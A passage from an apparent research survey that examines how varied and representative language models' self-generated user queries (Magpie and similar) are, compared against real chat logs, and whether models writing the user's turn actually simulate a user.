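To test how decoding settings affect diversity, Xu and colleagues generated queries at temperatures of 1, 1.1 and 1.2, combined with top-p values of 0.99, 0.995 and 1. For each combination, they averaged the distance from each query to its nearest neighbour. Higher values of both settings produced queries that were further apart. The researchers describe the gain in diversity as remarkable and the loss of quality as slight.

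Some of that gain may be noise. At higher temperatures, the model picks unlikely words more often, which can make a query incoherent and therefore far from every other query. The lower quality ratings at these temperatures fit this explanation. A better test would remove incoherent queries first, then check whether the rest cover more topics or only word the same topics more strangely.

Evenness gets the least attention. In Magpie-Pro, more than half of the queries fall into a single task category, information seeking. That category alone contributes more than 0.25 to the collision probability, so the effective number of task categories, which is the inverse of that probability, is below 4. Information seeking is a very broad category, though, so the queries within it may still cover a great variety of topics.

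### Magpie beside real users' messages

The only independent comparison of Magpie with a real chat log seems to be in *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction* (2025), which introduces a method for making instructions from web pages. It took 10,000 instructions from each dataset and calculated

diversity = 1 − (average cosine similarity over all pairs)

where a higher score means that the instructions are less alike.

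| Dataset | Origin of the instructions | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Real users | 0.93 |
| WebR-Pro | Model, working from web pages | 0.93 |
| Magpie | Model, working from the chat template | 0.92 |
| Evol-Instruct | Model, rewriting earlier instructions | 0.88 |
| OpenHermes | Mixture of public datasets | 0.87 |
| WebInstruct | Automatic method | 0.84 |

*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) contains the same figures, but they come from the same measurement, so they don't independently confirm it.

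Magpie scores nearly as high on this measure of diversity as real users' messages do. The result is more relevant than most because it measures queries rather than answers. But a very repetitive set can also score near the top of the scale. A set of only 14 completely unrelated messages, each repeated about 700 times, would also score 0.93, since two randomly chosen messages would be identical only one time in 14.

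Repeats barely affect the score either. If one query appeared 100 times in the sample, its copies would form 4,950 of roughly 50 million pairs and lower the score by about 0.0001. The result shows that Magpie's queries aren't all about one narrow subject, but not that they cover the same subjects as WildChat, because the calculation never compares a Magpie query with a WildChat message.

Recall, with WildChat as the reference set, would directly measure what share of real user queries have a close counterpart among Magpie's self-generated ones. Using Magpie as the reference set instead would show how many self-generated queries have no close counterpart among real ones. Both datasets are public, so most of the work would be computing the vectors.

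Real chat logs can be repetitive. *From REAL to SYNTHETIC* collected 1.92 million conversations from seven sources, including WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of a million chats with various models, and found much duplication among the tasks. The researchers grouped instructions whose embedding similarity exceeded 0.85 and kept one from each group. This and other cleaning left 690,000 conversations.

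That is a loss of 64%, but not all of it was duplicates, because the cleaning also removed conversations that were incomplete, not in English or too close to test questions. One of the seven sources, UltraChat, is also synthetic. Still, there were enough duplicates that a self-generated set with hardly any repeats could be less realistic than one with many.

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about users rather than messages. A random sample of WildChat users was not necessarily more diverse than recent synthetic datasets, but the log was large enough for the researchers to select 5,000 users who were substantially more diverse than any synthetic set they tested. A real log can therefore contain a long tail of unusual people even if a typical sample looks ordinary, and an average over random pairs gives that tail little weight.

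Real logs also differ a lot from each other. *From REAL to SYNTHETIC* reports vocabulary variety scores of 86.58 for WildChat and 59.94 for LMSYS-Chat-1M. Alpaca, with its 175 starting tasks, scores 64.08. If Magpie matched one log's score, it would be far from the other's, and the score would reveal little about topics in either case.

### The missing duplicate rate

There seems to be no published count of the repeats in Magpie's raw datasets, but indirect evidence suggests that one would be worth making. *GenQA* (2024) tested several ways of prompting a model for questions, generating 3,000 examples with each. Examples generated from one fixed prompt were more similar to their nearest neighbours and included more duplicates than those generated from varied prompts. Magpie also uses one fixed input, but that input sets no task and leaves the model far more freedom than a request for a question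 does.

*VOYAGER* (2025) presents a method for producing varied datasets and reports that it improves Vendi score by an average of 4.12 times over default prompting on reasoning tasks. Models can evidently write a much wider range of problems than they do when simply asked repeatedly. A million samples from an empty template may likewise understate the range of queries the model could write.

*SmolLM2* (2025) describes a later dataset, MagPie-Ultra, which contains a million three-turn conversations generated with the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Its developers used system messages to balance the content, then removed conversations with similar meanings, so the finished dataset can't show how varied the model's queries would have been without these steps.

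### How post-training reduces variety in answers

Several studies have found that aligned models write less varied text than base models, and that the chat template increases the difference. Most of these studies measured answers rather than user queries.

Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five aligned models the same instructions with and without a full chat template. The nine tasks included answering everyday questions, finishing stories and inventing news items. For most tasks, they generated ten answers to each of 512 prompts and measured the average distance between answers to the same prompt.

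Variety was lower with the template in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model that wrote Magpie-Air, had a variety score of 0.38 on one set of story completions without the template and 0.19 with it. When the researchers asked for 1,024 random news headlines, the plain prompt produced a mixture of sport, health, politics and other subjects, while the templated prompt produced mostly science news.

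The results for the open-ended tasks are harder to interpret. The paper defines their diversity as entropy divided by its maximum, which can't exceed 1, yet several of the reported scores are above 4. The published figures must come from a different formula, so the sizes of the gaps in these results are uncertain. The distances for the stories and everyday questions don't have this problem.

Yun and colleagues also removed the template in stages. Replacing the special tokens with meaningless ones restored only a little variety. Plain-text labels for the user and assistant still produced less varied answers than the bare instruction. This suggests that the layout of a conversation narrows the output even without the exact tokens from training. The template also made the model's next-token predictions less spread out, so the course of its answer was set earlier.

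Part of the extra variety without a template could come from the model losing track of the task. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) found that plain prompts often led to repetitive text or text that wasn't a story, especially with base models, so they supplied the first 20 tokens of a human-written story. Each model then wrote 50 stories for each of 53 writing prompts.

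With that control in place, the aligned versions of five models still wrote less varied stories than the base versions. The chat template reduced variety further on almost every measure. After post-training, a larger share of the generated stories resembled human ones (higher precision), but together they covered less of the range of human stories (lower recall).

Peeperkorn and colleagues also measured how varied two OLMo models' stories were after each stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning reduced variety, direct preference optimisation reduced it most, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers had little further effect.

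### Narrower problems and emails

Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025), in *BARE*, studied texts closer to user queries. They gave the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-70B three examples of a kind of text and had each version generate more. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the generated texts, so a lower number means more variety.

| Generated text | Base model | Instruct model |
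|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 0.313 | 0.421 |
| Emails | 0.350 | 0.450 |
| Newsgroup messages | 0.162 | 0.256 |
| Questions about the output of code | 0.468 | 0.389 |

In three of the four cases, the instruct model wrote texts that were more alike than the base model's, even though the researchers sampled the instruct model at a temperature of 1.0 and the base model at 0.7. They attribute the exception to the base model copying phrases from its examples. In 500 attempts at newsgroup messages, the base model covered 19 of the 20 newsgroups and the instruct model covered 14.

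The maths problems could pass for user queries, but the model wrote them when asked for problems, and it included solutions. The three examples may also have narrowed the output, as the starting tasks did in Self-Instruct. An empty template has no examples, so the 0.421 figure may not apply to Magpie.

*BARE* also helps to explain how queries can seem realistic individually but still be too narrow as a group. The researchers mixed one generated text with three real ones and asked GPT-4o to pick the text of lowest quality. Random guessing would miss the generated text 75% of the time, and GPT-4o did worse than that on some of the instruct model's texts. The researchers suggest that the instruct model kept to common patterns, while the real collections included unusual entries that GPT-4o mistook for synthetic ones.

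A person reading Magpie's queries could make the same mistake, because they can't see the odd messages that real users would have sent.

Embedding scores can also exaggerate variety. *BARE* reports that telling GPT-4o to write maths problems as a series of different personas lowered their average similarity from 0.427 to 0.308, slightly below the base model's. The paper attributes the drop more to incidental details than to the problems themselves. Self-generated queries that mention many kinds of people and settings could likewise look more varied than the tasks they contain.

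### Whether queries lose variety too

These results give some reason to expect less diverse queries after post-training. The same weights produce queries and answers, so if a model has become more confident in its predictions generally, its user turns should become more predictable.

There is also good reason to expect a smaller loss. Direct preference optimisation, the training stage that most reduced the variety of stories, scores only the assistant's replies, so it doesn't reward any particular kind of question. The template's header might also leave the next token more open in the user's turn than in the assistant's, because user headers come before everything from exam questions to pasted code, while assistant headers come before replies in a fairly consistent style.

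The OLMo 2 checkpoints would allow a direct test, because the Allen Institute has published the model at each stage. Researchers could draw 100,000 queries from every version with the same pre-query template, at temperature 1 and with no tokens excluded. They would remove outputs that weren't user messages, take equal numbers from each version, and compare the samples' Vendi scores and recall against real opening messages from WildChat. As in the experiment with the imaginary animal, the base model would need a plain-text "User:" label.

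If the variety of queries fell during supervised fine-tuning and then stayed level through preference optimisation, the variety lost in preference optimisation would be limited to answers. If it fell further during preference optimisation, that would mean training on replies had narrowed the queries too, and queries from a heavily optimised model would be a poor guide to the range of requests it had seen in training.

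## Which topics, tasks and kinds of user are over- or under-represented

A kind of query is over- or under-represented in a set of self-generated queries if it is more or less common there than in a reference set, so any claim of skew needs a stated reference. Suppose maths makes up 3% of real users' requests, 40% of a model's training prompts and 20% of its self-generated queries. Maths is then over-represented compared with real users' requests, but under-represented compared with the training prompts.

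For one category c, the simplest measure is a ratio:

skew(c) = p(c) / r(c)

Here p(c) is the category's share of the self-generated queries and r(c) is its share of the reference set. For all categories together, the distance

D = ½ Σ_c |p(c) − r(c)|

is the share of queries that would have to change category for the two sets to match.

OLMo 2's queries can be compared with both real usage and its training prompts, but Llama 3's can only be compared with real usage because Meta keeps that model's training prompts private.

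### Magpie's task mix

Xu and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct choose one main label from a list of 12 for each query. In Magpie-Pro, information seeking made up more than half of the queries, followed by creative writing, advice seeking, planning and maths. Magpie-Air had a similar mix but less creative writing.

The labels are rough. The paper gives the message about a two-coloured cup of coffee as an example of information seeking, but lists "What does 'sdrawkcaB' mean?", which is a request for information, under "others". There is also no label for greetings, translation or questions about the model itself, so the published shares don't show whether Llama 3 ever writes such messages.

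The paper says this mix matches what people ask for in practice. Its only cited source for this is AlpacaEval, a test with 805 instructions, which it describes as a selection from real user interactions. However, *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) says AlpacaEval's tasks come from several alignment datasets and marks it as not drawn from real users. Three researchers, including Lin, co-wrote both papers.

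More than half of AlpacaEval's queries seek information, while 6% are about coding and 3% about maths. Magpie-Pro has a similar mix, but this is only weak evidence that it reflects what real users ask. Arena-Hard's queries do come from real users, and more than 57% are about coding and debugging, but its developers wanted challenging queries, so it isn't a representative sample either.

The WildBench test draws on WildChat and uses a similar list of 12 tasks. Its mix is more balanced than AlpacaEval's or Arena-Hard's, and Lin and colleagues tried to preserve WildChat's proportions. They also removed messages shorter than 10 tokens and tasks that all their rating models marked as easy, which probably cut many quick factual questions.

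### Three pictures of real usage

*How2Everything* (2026) is a better reference. It sorts two public chat logs into 23 types of request and compares the results with figures that OpenAI researchers published for ChatGPT in 2025. The table shows the percentage of conversations for ten of these types.

| Type of request | ChatGPT | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat-4.8M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific information | 18.3 | 13.5 | 8.7 |
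| Editing or critique of a supplied text | 10.6 | 6.5 | 13.2 |
| Tutoring or teaching | 10.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| How-to advice | 8.5 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Health, fitness, beauty or self-care | 5.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Computer programming | 4.2 | 13.2 | 8.8 |
| Mathematical calculation | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Greetings and chitchat | 2.0 | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Fiction | 1.4 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Questions about the model | 0.4 | 4.7 | 1.1 |

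Information seeking is probably over-represented in Magpie-Pro. The closest match to Magpie's "information seeking" category is "specific information", which never exceeds 18.3%. Adding tutoring, how-to advice, health, shopping and recipes raises the total to 45.7% for ChatGPT, 28.9% for LMSYS-Chat-1M and 21.4% for WildChat, all still below Magpie-Pro's share. That share is at least 2.7 times ChatGPT's on the narrow match and at least 1.1 times on the broad one.

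Coding and editing are probably under-represented compared with some of these logs. In Magpie-Pro, both rank below five other categories, one of which makes up more than half the queries, so each must be below 10%. Programming makes up 13.2% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, and editing makes up 13.2% of WildChat. Editing may be rare partly because users normally paste in a text, which the model would have to invent. The paper's editing example needs little invented text because it asks about a single sentence.

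The three columns also differ a lot. Across all 23 types, D is 32% between ChatGPT and either public log, and 26% between the two logs. If D between a self-generated set and WildChat were 30%, the set would be about as close to WildChat as ChatGPT's real traffic is.

*How2Everything* says the public logs are skewed because both come from open, unrestricted chat services rather than an ordinary consumer product. *WildVis* (2024), which maps conversations by meaning, found more creative writing in WildChat than in LMSYS-Chat-1M. It also found a separate cluster of requests for prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat, and unusual clusters about chemistry in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

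Some of the traffic may be automated. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) searched the larger version of WildChat for conversations that share their first 500 characters. The most common opening, a set of rules for an AI character in a gaming group, occurs about 200,000 times. Nine of the ten most common openings arrived in intense bursts after September 2024, which suggests automated use. If a model never wrote these openings, its queries would match the log less closely but might better represent the log's human users.

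The method of counting can matter as much as the choice of log. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), which introduced the dataset of that name, grouped prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 clusters and concluded that most questions were about coding and software. The classifier in *How2Everything* puts programming at 13.2% of the same log. The earlier analysis left out prompts of fewer than 32 characters and included follow-up messages, which may explain part of the gap. A reliable comparison would use one model to label both Magpie's queries and a real log with the same categories. No published study seems to have done this.

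### Harmful requests

Xu and colleagues checked both datasets with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta. It flagged less than 1% of each.

| Category | Magpie-Air (%) | Magpie-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised advice | 0.636 | 0.446 |
| Non-violent crimes | 0.073 | 0.049 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 0.038 | 0.014 |
| Intellectual property | 0.026 | 0.074 |
| Privacy | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| Sexual content | 0.009 | 0.011 |
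| Suicide and self-harm | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Hate | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| All flagged categories, including those not shown | 0.873 | 0.653 |

Most of the flags are for specialised advice, which includes answers offering medical, legal or financial advice. Without this category, the totals fall to 0.24% and 0.21%. Sexual content accounts for only about 270 of Magpie-Air's three million examples.

People who want sexual or dangerous content are almost certainly under-represented in Magpie, because requests for it are far more common among real users. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, three of the 20 clusters of real users' messages were about unsafe topics. The clusters differ in size, so these topics don't necessarily make up 15% of requests, but a topic needs a substantial number of messages to form a cluster.

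The size of the gap is uncertain because the paper doesn't make clear whether the classifier assessed queries or responses. It describes the flagged examples as harmful queries in one sentence and unsafe responses in the next. If the classifier mainly assessed responses, it would have labeled a dangerous request safe whenever Llama 3 refused it. Running the classifier on the queries alone would resolve this uncertainty.

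### Language, length and spelling

Xu and colleagues don't break down their queries by language. All twelve of their general examples from the 70B model are in English. Their examples in other languages come from Qwen2-72B-Instruct, which wrote queries in Chinese, German, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian (the paper swaps the labels of the last two). Real logs contain many languages, and *LMSYS-Chat-1M* charts the 25 most common. Llama 3's queries probably under-represent speakers of languages other than English, but nobody seems to have published the proportions.

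On length, the available averages count the tokens in each turn and appear to combine the query with its answer.

| Dataset | Average tokens per turn | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie-Air | 426 | 217 |
| Magpie-Pro | 478 | 211 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 260 | 347 |
| WildChat | 727 | 819 |

The average lengths in Magpie fall between those in the two real logs, but Magpie's lengths vary much less. Their standard deviation is about half the average, while in the real logs it exceeds the average. The answers could explain part of this difference, since a single model wrote all of them in each Magpie dataset.

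If the queries are also more uniform, Magpie lacks very long and very short messages. WildBench tasks average 979 characters, compared with 165 for AlpacaEval tasks, because real users often paste in a lot of context. The WildBench average is somewhat high because Lin and colleagues excluded the shortest messages.

Evidence on very short messages comes from tools that answer questions by searching a set of documents. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) sampled 1,000 real queries to one such system and found that they averaged 7.0 words. Single words made up 8.8% of the queries, and only 21.0% were well-formed sentences. For comparison, the researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo write natural-sounding questions, which averaged 14.4 words. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) found a similar gap at a university, where students' questions averaged 6.8 words and synthetic ones averaged 15.7.

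The models in both studies had instructions to write questions, rather than just an empty user turn. People may also write differently to a search tool than to a general chatbot. Still, both results suggest that models tend to write longer and tidier questions than many people do.

There seems to be no published rate of spelling errors for Magpie. The English examples in the paper have no obvious mistakes, but the researchers selected them. A fair count would use raw queries sampled at temperature 1, because higher temperatures can introduce garbled words that look like typing errors.

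### Kinds of user

Most queries don't reveal the writer's age, job or country, so the evidence about users is indirect. The results so far suggest that people who type keywords, paste in documents or ask for forbidden content are under-represented. The typical Magpie user seems to ask a short, self-contained question, written out in full.

People with urgent practical needs may also be missing. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, 27.0% of the students' queries were about class schedules, compared with 8.3% of the synthetic ones. The three documents that students needed most accounted for 44.4% of the queries that the researchers could evaluate, while the top three accounted for 15.1% of the synthetic queries. The model spread its questions more evenly over the material because it didn't need any of the information itself. Llama 3 has no documents to cover when its input is an empty template, but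 it also has no practical needs to ask about.

Comparisons between kinds of user also depend on how users are counted. In an ordinary log, someone who sends 500 messages counts 500 times. Lin and colleagues kept only one conversation per device so that heavy users wouldn't dominate. Magpie's queries aren't linked to individual users, so they could resemble a log when it is counted by message but not when it is counted by person, or the reverse.

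### What the maths results show

Xu and colleagues say that models trained on Magpie data may do worse on reasoning tasks, which they attribute to the small share of reasoning queries. To test a remedy, they used system messages to generate 150,000 queries on maths, coding and reasoning, and added them to the 300,000 filtered queries from Magpie-Pro. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, after fine-tuning the Llama-3-8B base model on different datasets.

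| Training data | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Magpie-Pro, filtered | 47.92 |
| ShareGPT | 48.67 |
| WildChat | 48.75 |
| Magpie-Air, filtered | 52.24 |
| Magpie-Pro, filtered, with the added queries | 63.08 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 67.02 |
| Meta's own post-training (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) | 71.72 |

The added queries closed 64% of the gap between the filtered Magpie-Pro data and Meta's official model. Llama 3 can therefore write useful maths queries when a system message asks for them, but may write too few from the bare template to train a strong maths model.

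ShareGPT and WildChat contain real conversations and produced nearly the same score as Magpie-Pro, so the low score is not evidence that Magpie's topics are unrealistic. The ChatGPT figures show that maths is a small part of what people ask for, so even a perfectly realistic set of queries might produce a weak maths model.

The results fit better with a skew relative to Meta's training data, which probably contained more maths than users ask for. Even this is hard to establish from the scores, because the official model was trained on more than 10 million examples and with preference optimisation, and the added queries made the Magpie set 50% larger.

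Filtering also affects the mix of questions. Magpie-Air produced a better maths score than Magpie-Pro, even though a smaller model generated it. Magpie-Air's filter required at least medium difficulty, while the main Magpie-Pro filter had no difficulty requirement and may have kept more easy questions that need little reasoning.

### What other model families write about

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, compared the topics that 16 models from four families wrote about when given a neutral phrase to continue as plain text, without a chat template. They used 36 phrases, such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down." Their results may or may not carry over to user queries.

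Each model generated 16,000 samples, for a total of 256,000 across all models, at temperature 1 with a top-p of 0.9. After any text that had become repetitive was cut off, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, assigned a subject to each sample.

| Model family | Programming and maths (% of outputs) | Religion (% of outputs) | Advanced or expert (% of programming outputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 51.7 | under 0.05 | 68.2 |
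| Qwen | 22.7 | 2.6 | 35.7 |
| DeepSeek | 19.9 | 4.6 | 56.4 |
| Llama | lowest of the four | 1.9 | 27.6 |

Programming made up 27.1% of GPT-OSS's queries and maths 24.6%. Llama wrote most often about literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%). Qwen produced a distinct cluster of multiple-choice exam questions, which Kwon and Zou suspect reflects a large amount of exam data in its training.

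In 2025, Jack Morris published a larger analysis of one of these models, gpt-oss-20b. He examined 10 million outputs and also found mostly maths and code. He wrote that he had prompted the model with nothing, but that description doesn't identify the exact input, so the outputs may not be a sample of user queries either.

The wording of the neutral phrases affects the topics. Maths and programming ranked near the top after conversational openings, reasoning phrases and bare punctuation, while phrases like "This article presents," led to more medicine and biology. A model probably has no single default topic mix, because even a few neutral words suggest a type of document. A user header also suggests a type of document, one quite different from an article.

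A template might therefore change the proportions a great deal. Llama's tendency to write about literature is consistent with creative writing being the second-largest task in Magpie-Pro, but the two studies used different Llama models and different labels. Researchers could test the template's effect directly by taking existing Magpie queries from Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, both of which are among the 16 models, and labeling them with the prompt Kwon and Zou used.

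### Possible causes of the skew

The training mix is the most obvious cause. The clearest evidence comes from specialised models. The coding and maths models in the Magpie paper wrote coding and maths queries, and Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained on little except maths problems, wrote maths problems. Models in the same family also write about similar topics, which fits this explanation. Kwon and Zou measured a similarity of 0.93 between the topic shares of the instruct and reasoning versions of Qwen3-235B, where 1 means identical shares. These two versions had different post-training, so much of the similarity may come from earlier training stages. If so, self-generated topics would be a poor guide to the post-training prompts in particular.

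A topic's rarity in a model's outputs is also only weak evidence that the model had little training on it. Law made up less than 0.2% of GPT-OSS's outputs, the lowest share of any model family, but Kwon and Zou note that GPT-OSS doesn't necessarily do worse on law benchmarks.

Safety and refusal prompts make up 11.8% of the Tulu 3 mix. If they made up as much of Llama 3's post-training, and the model wrote queries in the same proportions, Llama Guard should have flagged many more queries as harmful. Safety training could explain why there were so few, perhaps by making a model less likely to produce harmful text in any role, including the user's. Loss masking is another possible reason, or Meta may have used fewer dangerous requests.

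Sampling settings probably have a smaller effect on Magpie's broad categories. Most of its queries were sampled at temperatures above 1, so information seeking might be somewhat more or less common at temperature 1. Labelling only the 300,000 Magpie-Pro queries sampled at temperature 1 would show how much difference temperature made. The top-p of 0.9 in Kwon and Zou's experiment restricts sampling more and could have removed some rare topics entirely.

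The labelling model may matter more. Xu and colleagues had a second model check the quality and difficulty ratings, but not the task labels. When Kwon and Zou compared three stronger labelling models on 32,768 samples, any two agreed on the subject 72% to 75% of the time. Typical disagreements were between medicine and biology, or computer science and maths. The main differences between model families remained with a different labeller, but the exact percentages changed. Labels from an 8B model are good enough to show that information seeking is common in Magpie-Pro, but not to establish a difference of a few percentage points.

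OLMo 2 is the best model for separating these causes because its developers have published the training prompts. Maths, coding and precise instruction-following make up at least 53.9% of the fine-tuning mix. Nobody seems to have published the topic shares of the model's self-generated queries. The retraining results on GSM8K and IFEval weakly suggest that these queries include a larger share of school maths problems and a smaller share of precisely worded instructions than the fine-tuning mix, although filtering by Gemini could have caused the same pattern.

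To find out, researchers could take a random sample of the 939,000 training prompts and an equal number of raw queries, label both with the same model and calculate D. The base model would again be the baseline. Comparing the queries with real opening messages from WildChat as well would show whether OLMo 2's queries are closer to what people ask or to its training prompts.

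## Whether the model is simulating a user

A model's second message as the user is better evidence of whether it is simulating a person than its first. A model can write an opening request, such as how to build a nest, without representing anyone's purpose, because a plausible request is only a line or two of text. The second message responds to an answer, and a person who had a purpose in asking would react differently to a useful answer than to a useless one.

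### Three readings of a self-generated query

There are at least three ways to read a query that a model writes in the user's place:

- **Simulated user:** the model represents a person with a goal, and the query expresses that goal.
- **Prompt pattern:** the model reproduces the form of prompts from its training, without representing a person who might have sent them.
- **Displaced assistant:** the assistant character that post-training creates keeps writing, but under the user's header.

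All three allow for a plausible opening request. They differ in what they predict after the assistant has answered.

| Reading | Expected second message |
|---|---|
| Simulated user | A reaction to that particular answer, such as a correction or a further question |
| Prompt pattern | Another self-contained task, or the first one again, whatever the answer contained |
| Displaced assistant | More of the answer, a check of it, or a plan for writing it |

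The simulated-user reading doesn't require the model to have one definite person in mind. If q is the first query, a the answer and m the next user message, then

p(m | q, a) = Σ_u p(u | q, a) · p(m | u, q, a)

where u ranges over possible users. The first query makes some users more likely than others, and the second message should fit those who remain. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* describes base models in similar terms, as mixtures of personas. A few traits don't pick out a single person, so two runs from the same description can invent conflicting details without either being a mistake.

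The predictions overlap in practice. A model trained on many long conversations could learn follow-ups as a pattern in the text, so a good second message doesn't prove that it represents a user. Nor does a bad one prove that it doesn't, because the model might represent users internally and still not write a good follow-up.

### Writing the user's next message

Xu and colleagues extended Magpie to conversations with several turns. Once the model has answered its own query, the program adds another user header and lets the model continue. They noticed that the model "may occasionally forget its role as the user", especially the 8B version of Llama 3. They don't report how often this happened. To reduce the problem, they added a system message that reminds the model of its role and of the earlier conversation, so the follow-up queries are partly a product of instructions.

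*Beyond the Assistant Turn* tests what 11 open-weight models write without a reminder. The models are eight sizes of Qwen3.5, two of OpenAI's gpt-oss, and GLM-4.7. Each model answered questions from five test sets covering school maths (GSM8K), expert-level science (two versions of GPQA) and instructions with precise constraints (IFEval and IFBench). The researchers then added a user header after the answer, and the same model wrote the next message.

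Another language model, gpt-5.4-mini, labeled each message by whether it was a genuine follow-up, one that reacted to or built on something specific in the conversation. Its labels matched those of human annotators in 90.5% of the cases they checked.

At temperature 0, where the program always picks the most likely token, most models wrote almost no genuine follow-ups. The main exceptions were on the harder GPQA set, where the two gpt-oss models reached 17% and 21% and the 9B Qwen model reached 13%. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5. "Active" parameters are the ones a model uses for each token, when it doesn't use all of them.

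| Qwen3.5 model | Correct answers on GSM8K (%) | Follow-ups on GSM8K, temperature 0 (%) | Follow-ups on GSM8K, temperature 1 (%) | Follow-ups on IFBench, temperature 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 41.6 | 1.0 | 13.7 | 27.7 |
| 2B | 62.2 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 21.7 |
| 4B | 86.5 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 25.0 |
| 9B | 89.5 | 0.5 | 7.7 | 36.0 |
| 27B | 95.8 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 30.7 |
| 35B (3B active) | 95.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 13.3 |
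| 122B (10B active) | 95.9 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 25.3 |
| 397B (17B active) | 96.8 | 0.8 | 18.0 | 43.7 |

Larger models answered more questions correctly, but the number of follow-ups didn't rise steadily with model size. At temperature 1, the smallest model wrote more follow-ups than the 122B model on both test sets.

Sampling at temperature 1 follows the model's own probabilities, so 22% is the better estimate of how often the 27B model's user messages are follow-ups at this point. Most of the messages were still something else.

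Part of the shortfall may come from cases where the user would have nothing left to ask. The closest a model can come to showing that the user has left is to write an empty message, which the judge counts as a failure. The 397B model often wrote empty or one-token messages, and some of these could be reasonable predictions that the user would stop there.

The researchers also used real conversations, mostly about health, in which the person did write again. They report higher follow-up rates there, from 19% to 48%, although the larger gpt-oss model's rate on the health conversations was only 4.8%, according to their appendix. A model with low rates on test questions may therefore still be able to write follow-ups in a setting where people normally would.

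### What the models write instead

The failures differ by model family.

| Content of the user's message | Qwen3.5 (%) | gpt-oss (%) | GLM-4.7 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier prompt again | 78.5 | 11.9 | 20.2 |
| The assistant's answer, repeated or continued | 0.0 | 70.2 | 23.0 |
| Planning for an answer | 0.4 | 6.8 | 43.0 |
| Empty or nearly empty | 16.6 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| Malformed text | 0.8 | 1.0 | 10.8 |
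| A new task | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Plausible follow-up | 2.1 | 4.2 | 1.9 |

Qwen3.5 usually repeats the question. In one example, the 27B model correctly worked out how many arm-wrestling opponents a man lost to, then repeated the original problem character for character. This fits the prompt-pattern reading, since the model fills the user's turn with a task and ignores the answer. It almost never writes a new task, perhaps because a prompt already in the conversation is easier to predict than a new one.

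In the other two families, the user turns look more like something an assistant would write. After gpt-oss-120b had added up the fabric needed for a robe, its "user" checked that the answer had the right final line and used no more than six steps. GLM-4.7 wrote a résumé, then used the user's turn to set out a thinking process for writing one. But after GLM had written two cover letters, its "user" sounded just like a dissatisfied customer, replying that the concise version was too long and asking for a shorter one.

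The assistant's voice can also appear in the opening turn. *Extracting alignment data in open models* shows two outputs from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct when it was given only the start of its template. In one, someone asks for help with a Python error and pastes in the code. The other makes no request. It begins "Okay, so I need to figure out the value of the expression" and starts solving an infinite nested square root.

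The model could have produced that output by writing as the assistant in the user's turn, or the output may reflect worked solutions in the training data that didn't clearly separate the problem from the solver. One sample isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Interrupted answers and direct questions

To check that its measure responded to the conversation, *Beyond the Assistant Turn* cut a quarter of the tokens or 25 tokens, whichever was more, from the end of each answer. The model then wrote the user's message again at temperature 0. A model that takes the answer into account should have something obvious to react to when the answer is cut off.

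| Model | GSM8K, full answer (%) | GSM8K, cut answer (%) | GPQA Diamond, full answer (%) | GPQA Diamond, cut answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.8 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.2 | 5.8 | 1.0 | 18.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | 24.2 | 20.7 | 65.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 1.0 | 55.0 | 2.0 | 39.4 |

GLM's rate on GSM8K rose from 1% to 55%. In the published example, its user tells the assistant to complete the answer. Qwen3.5-27B's rate didn't change, which again suggests that it was repeating prompts with little regard for the answer.

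The large increases show that GLM and gpt-oss use the content of the answer when they write in the user's turn. They are weaker evidence that the models are simulating a user, because the judge accepts some messages that a user would be unlikely to send. For example, it passed as genuine a message in which gpt-oss-120b wrote under the user header that "we need to decide" whether a molecule is chiral, then began to work it out. The researchers call this a grounded continuation, but it reads like the assistant finishing its own analysis. Cutting an answer short leaves more to finish, so part of the increase for gpt-oss may come from the model continuing as the assistant in the user's turn.

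The paper also reports two different rates for gpt-oss-20b on complete GPQA Diamond answers, 1.0% in the truncation table and 20.7% in the main results. If the higher figure is right, truncation did not raise the model's rate on that benchmark. The GLM result doesn't have this problem.

In a second test, the researchers left the answer whole and added a general question such as "What do you think?" In one case, GLM-4.7 had written a poem about a eucalyptus tree. Writing as the user, it then praised the poem but pointed out that the request had been for at least 350 words. This is close to what we would expect if the model were simulating a user, since the complaint connects the answer to the user's original aim. Such responses were unusual, however. Adding a question changed 99% of GLM's messages on IFBench, but raised its rate of genuine follow-ups only from 4.7% to 5.0%.

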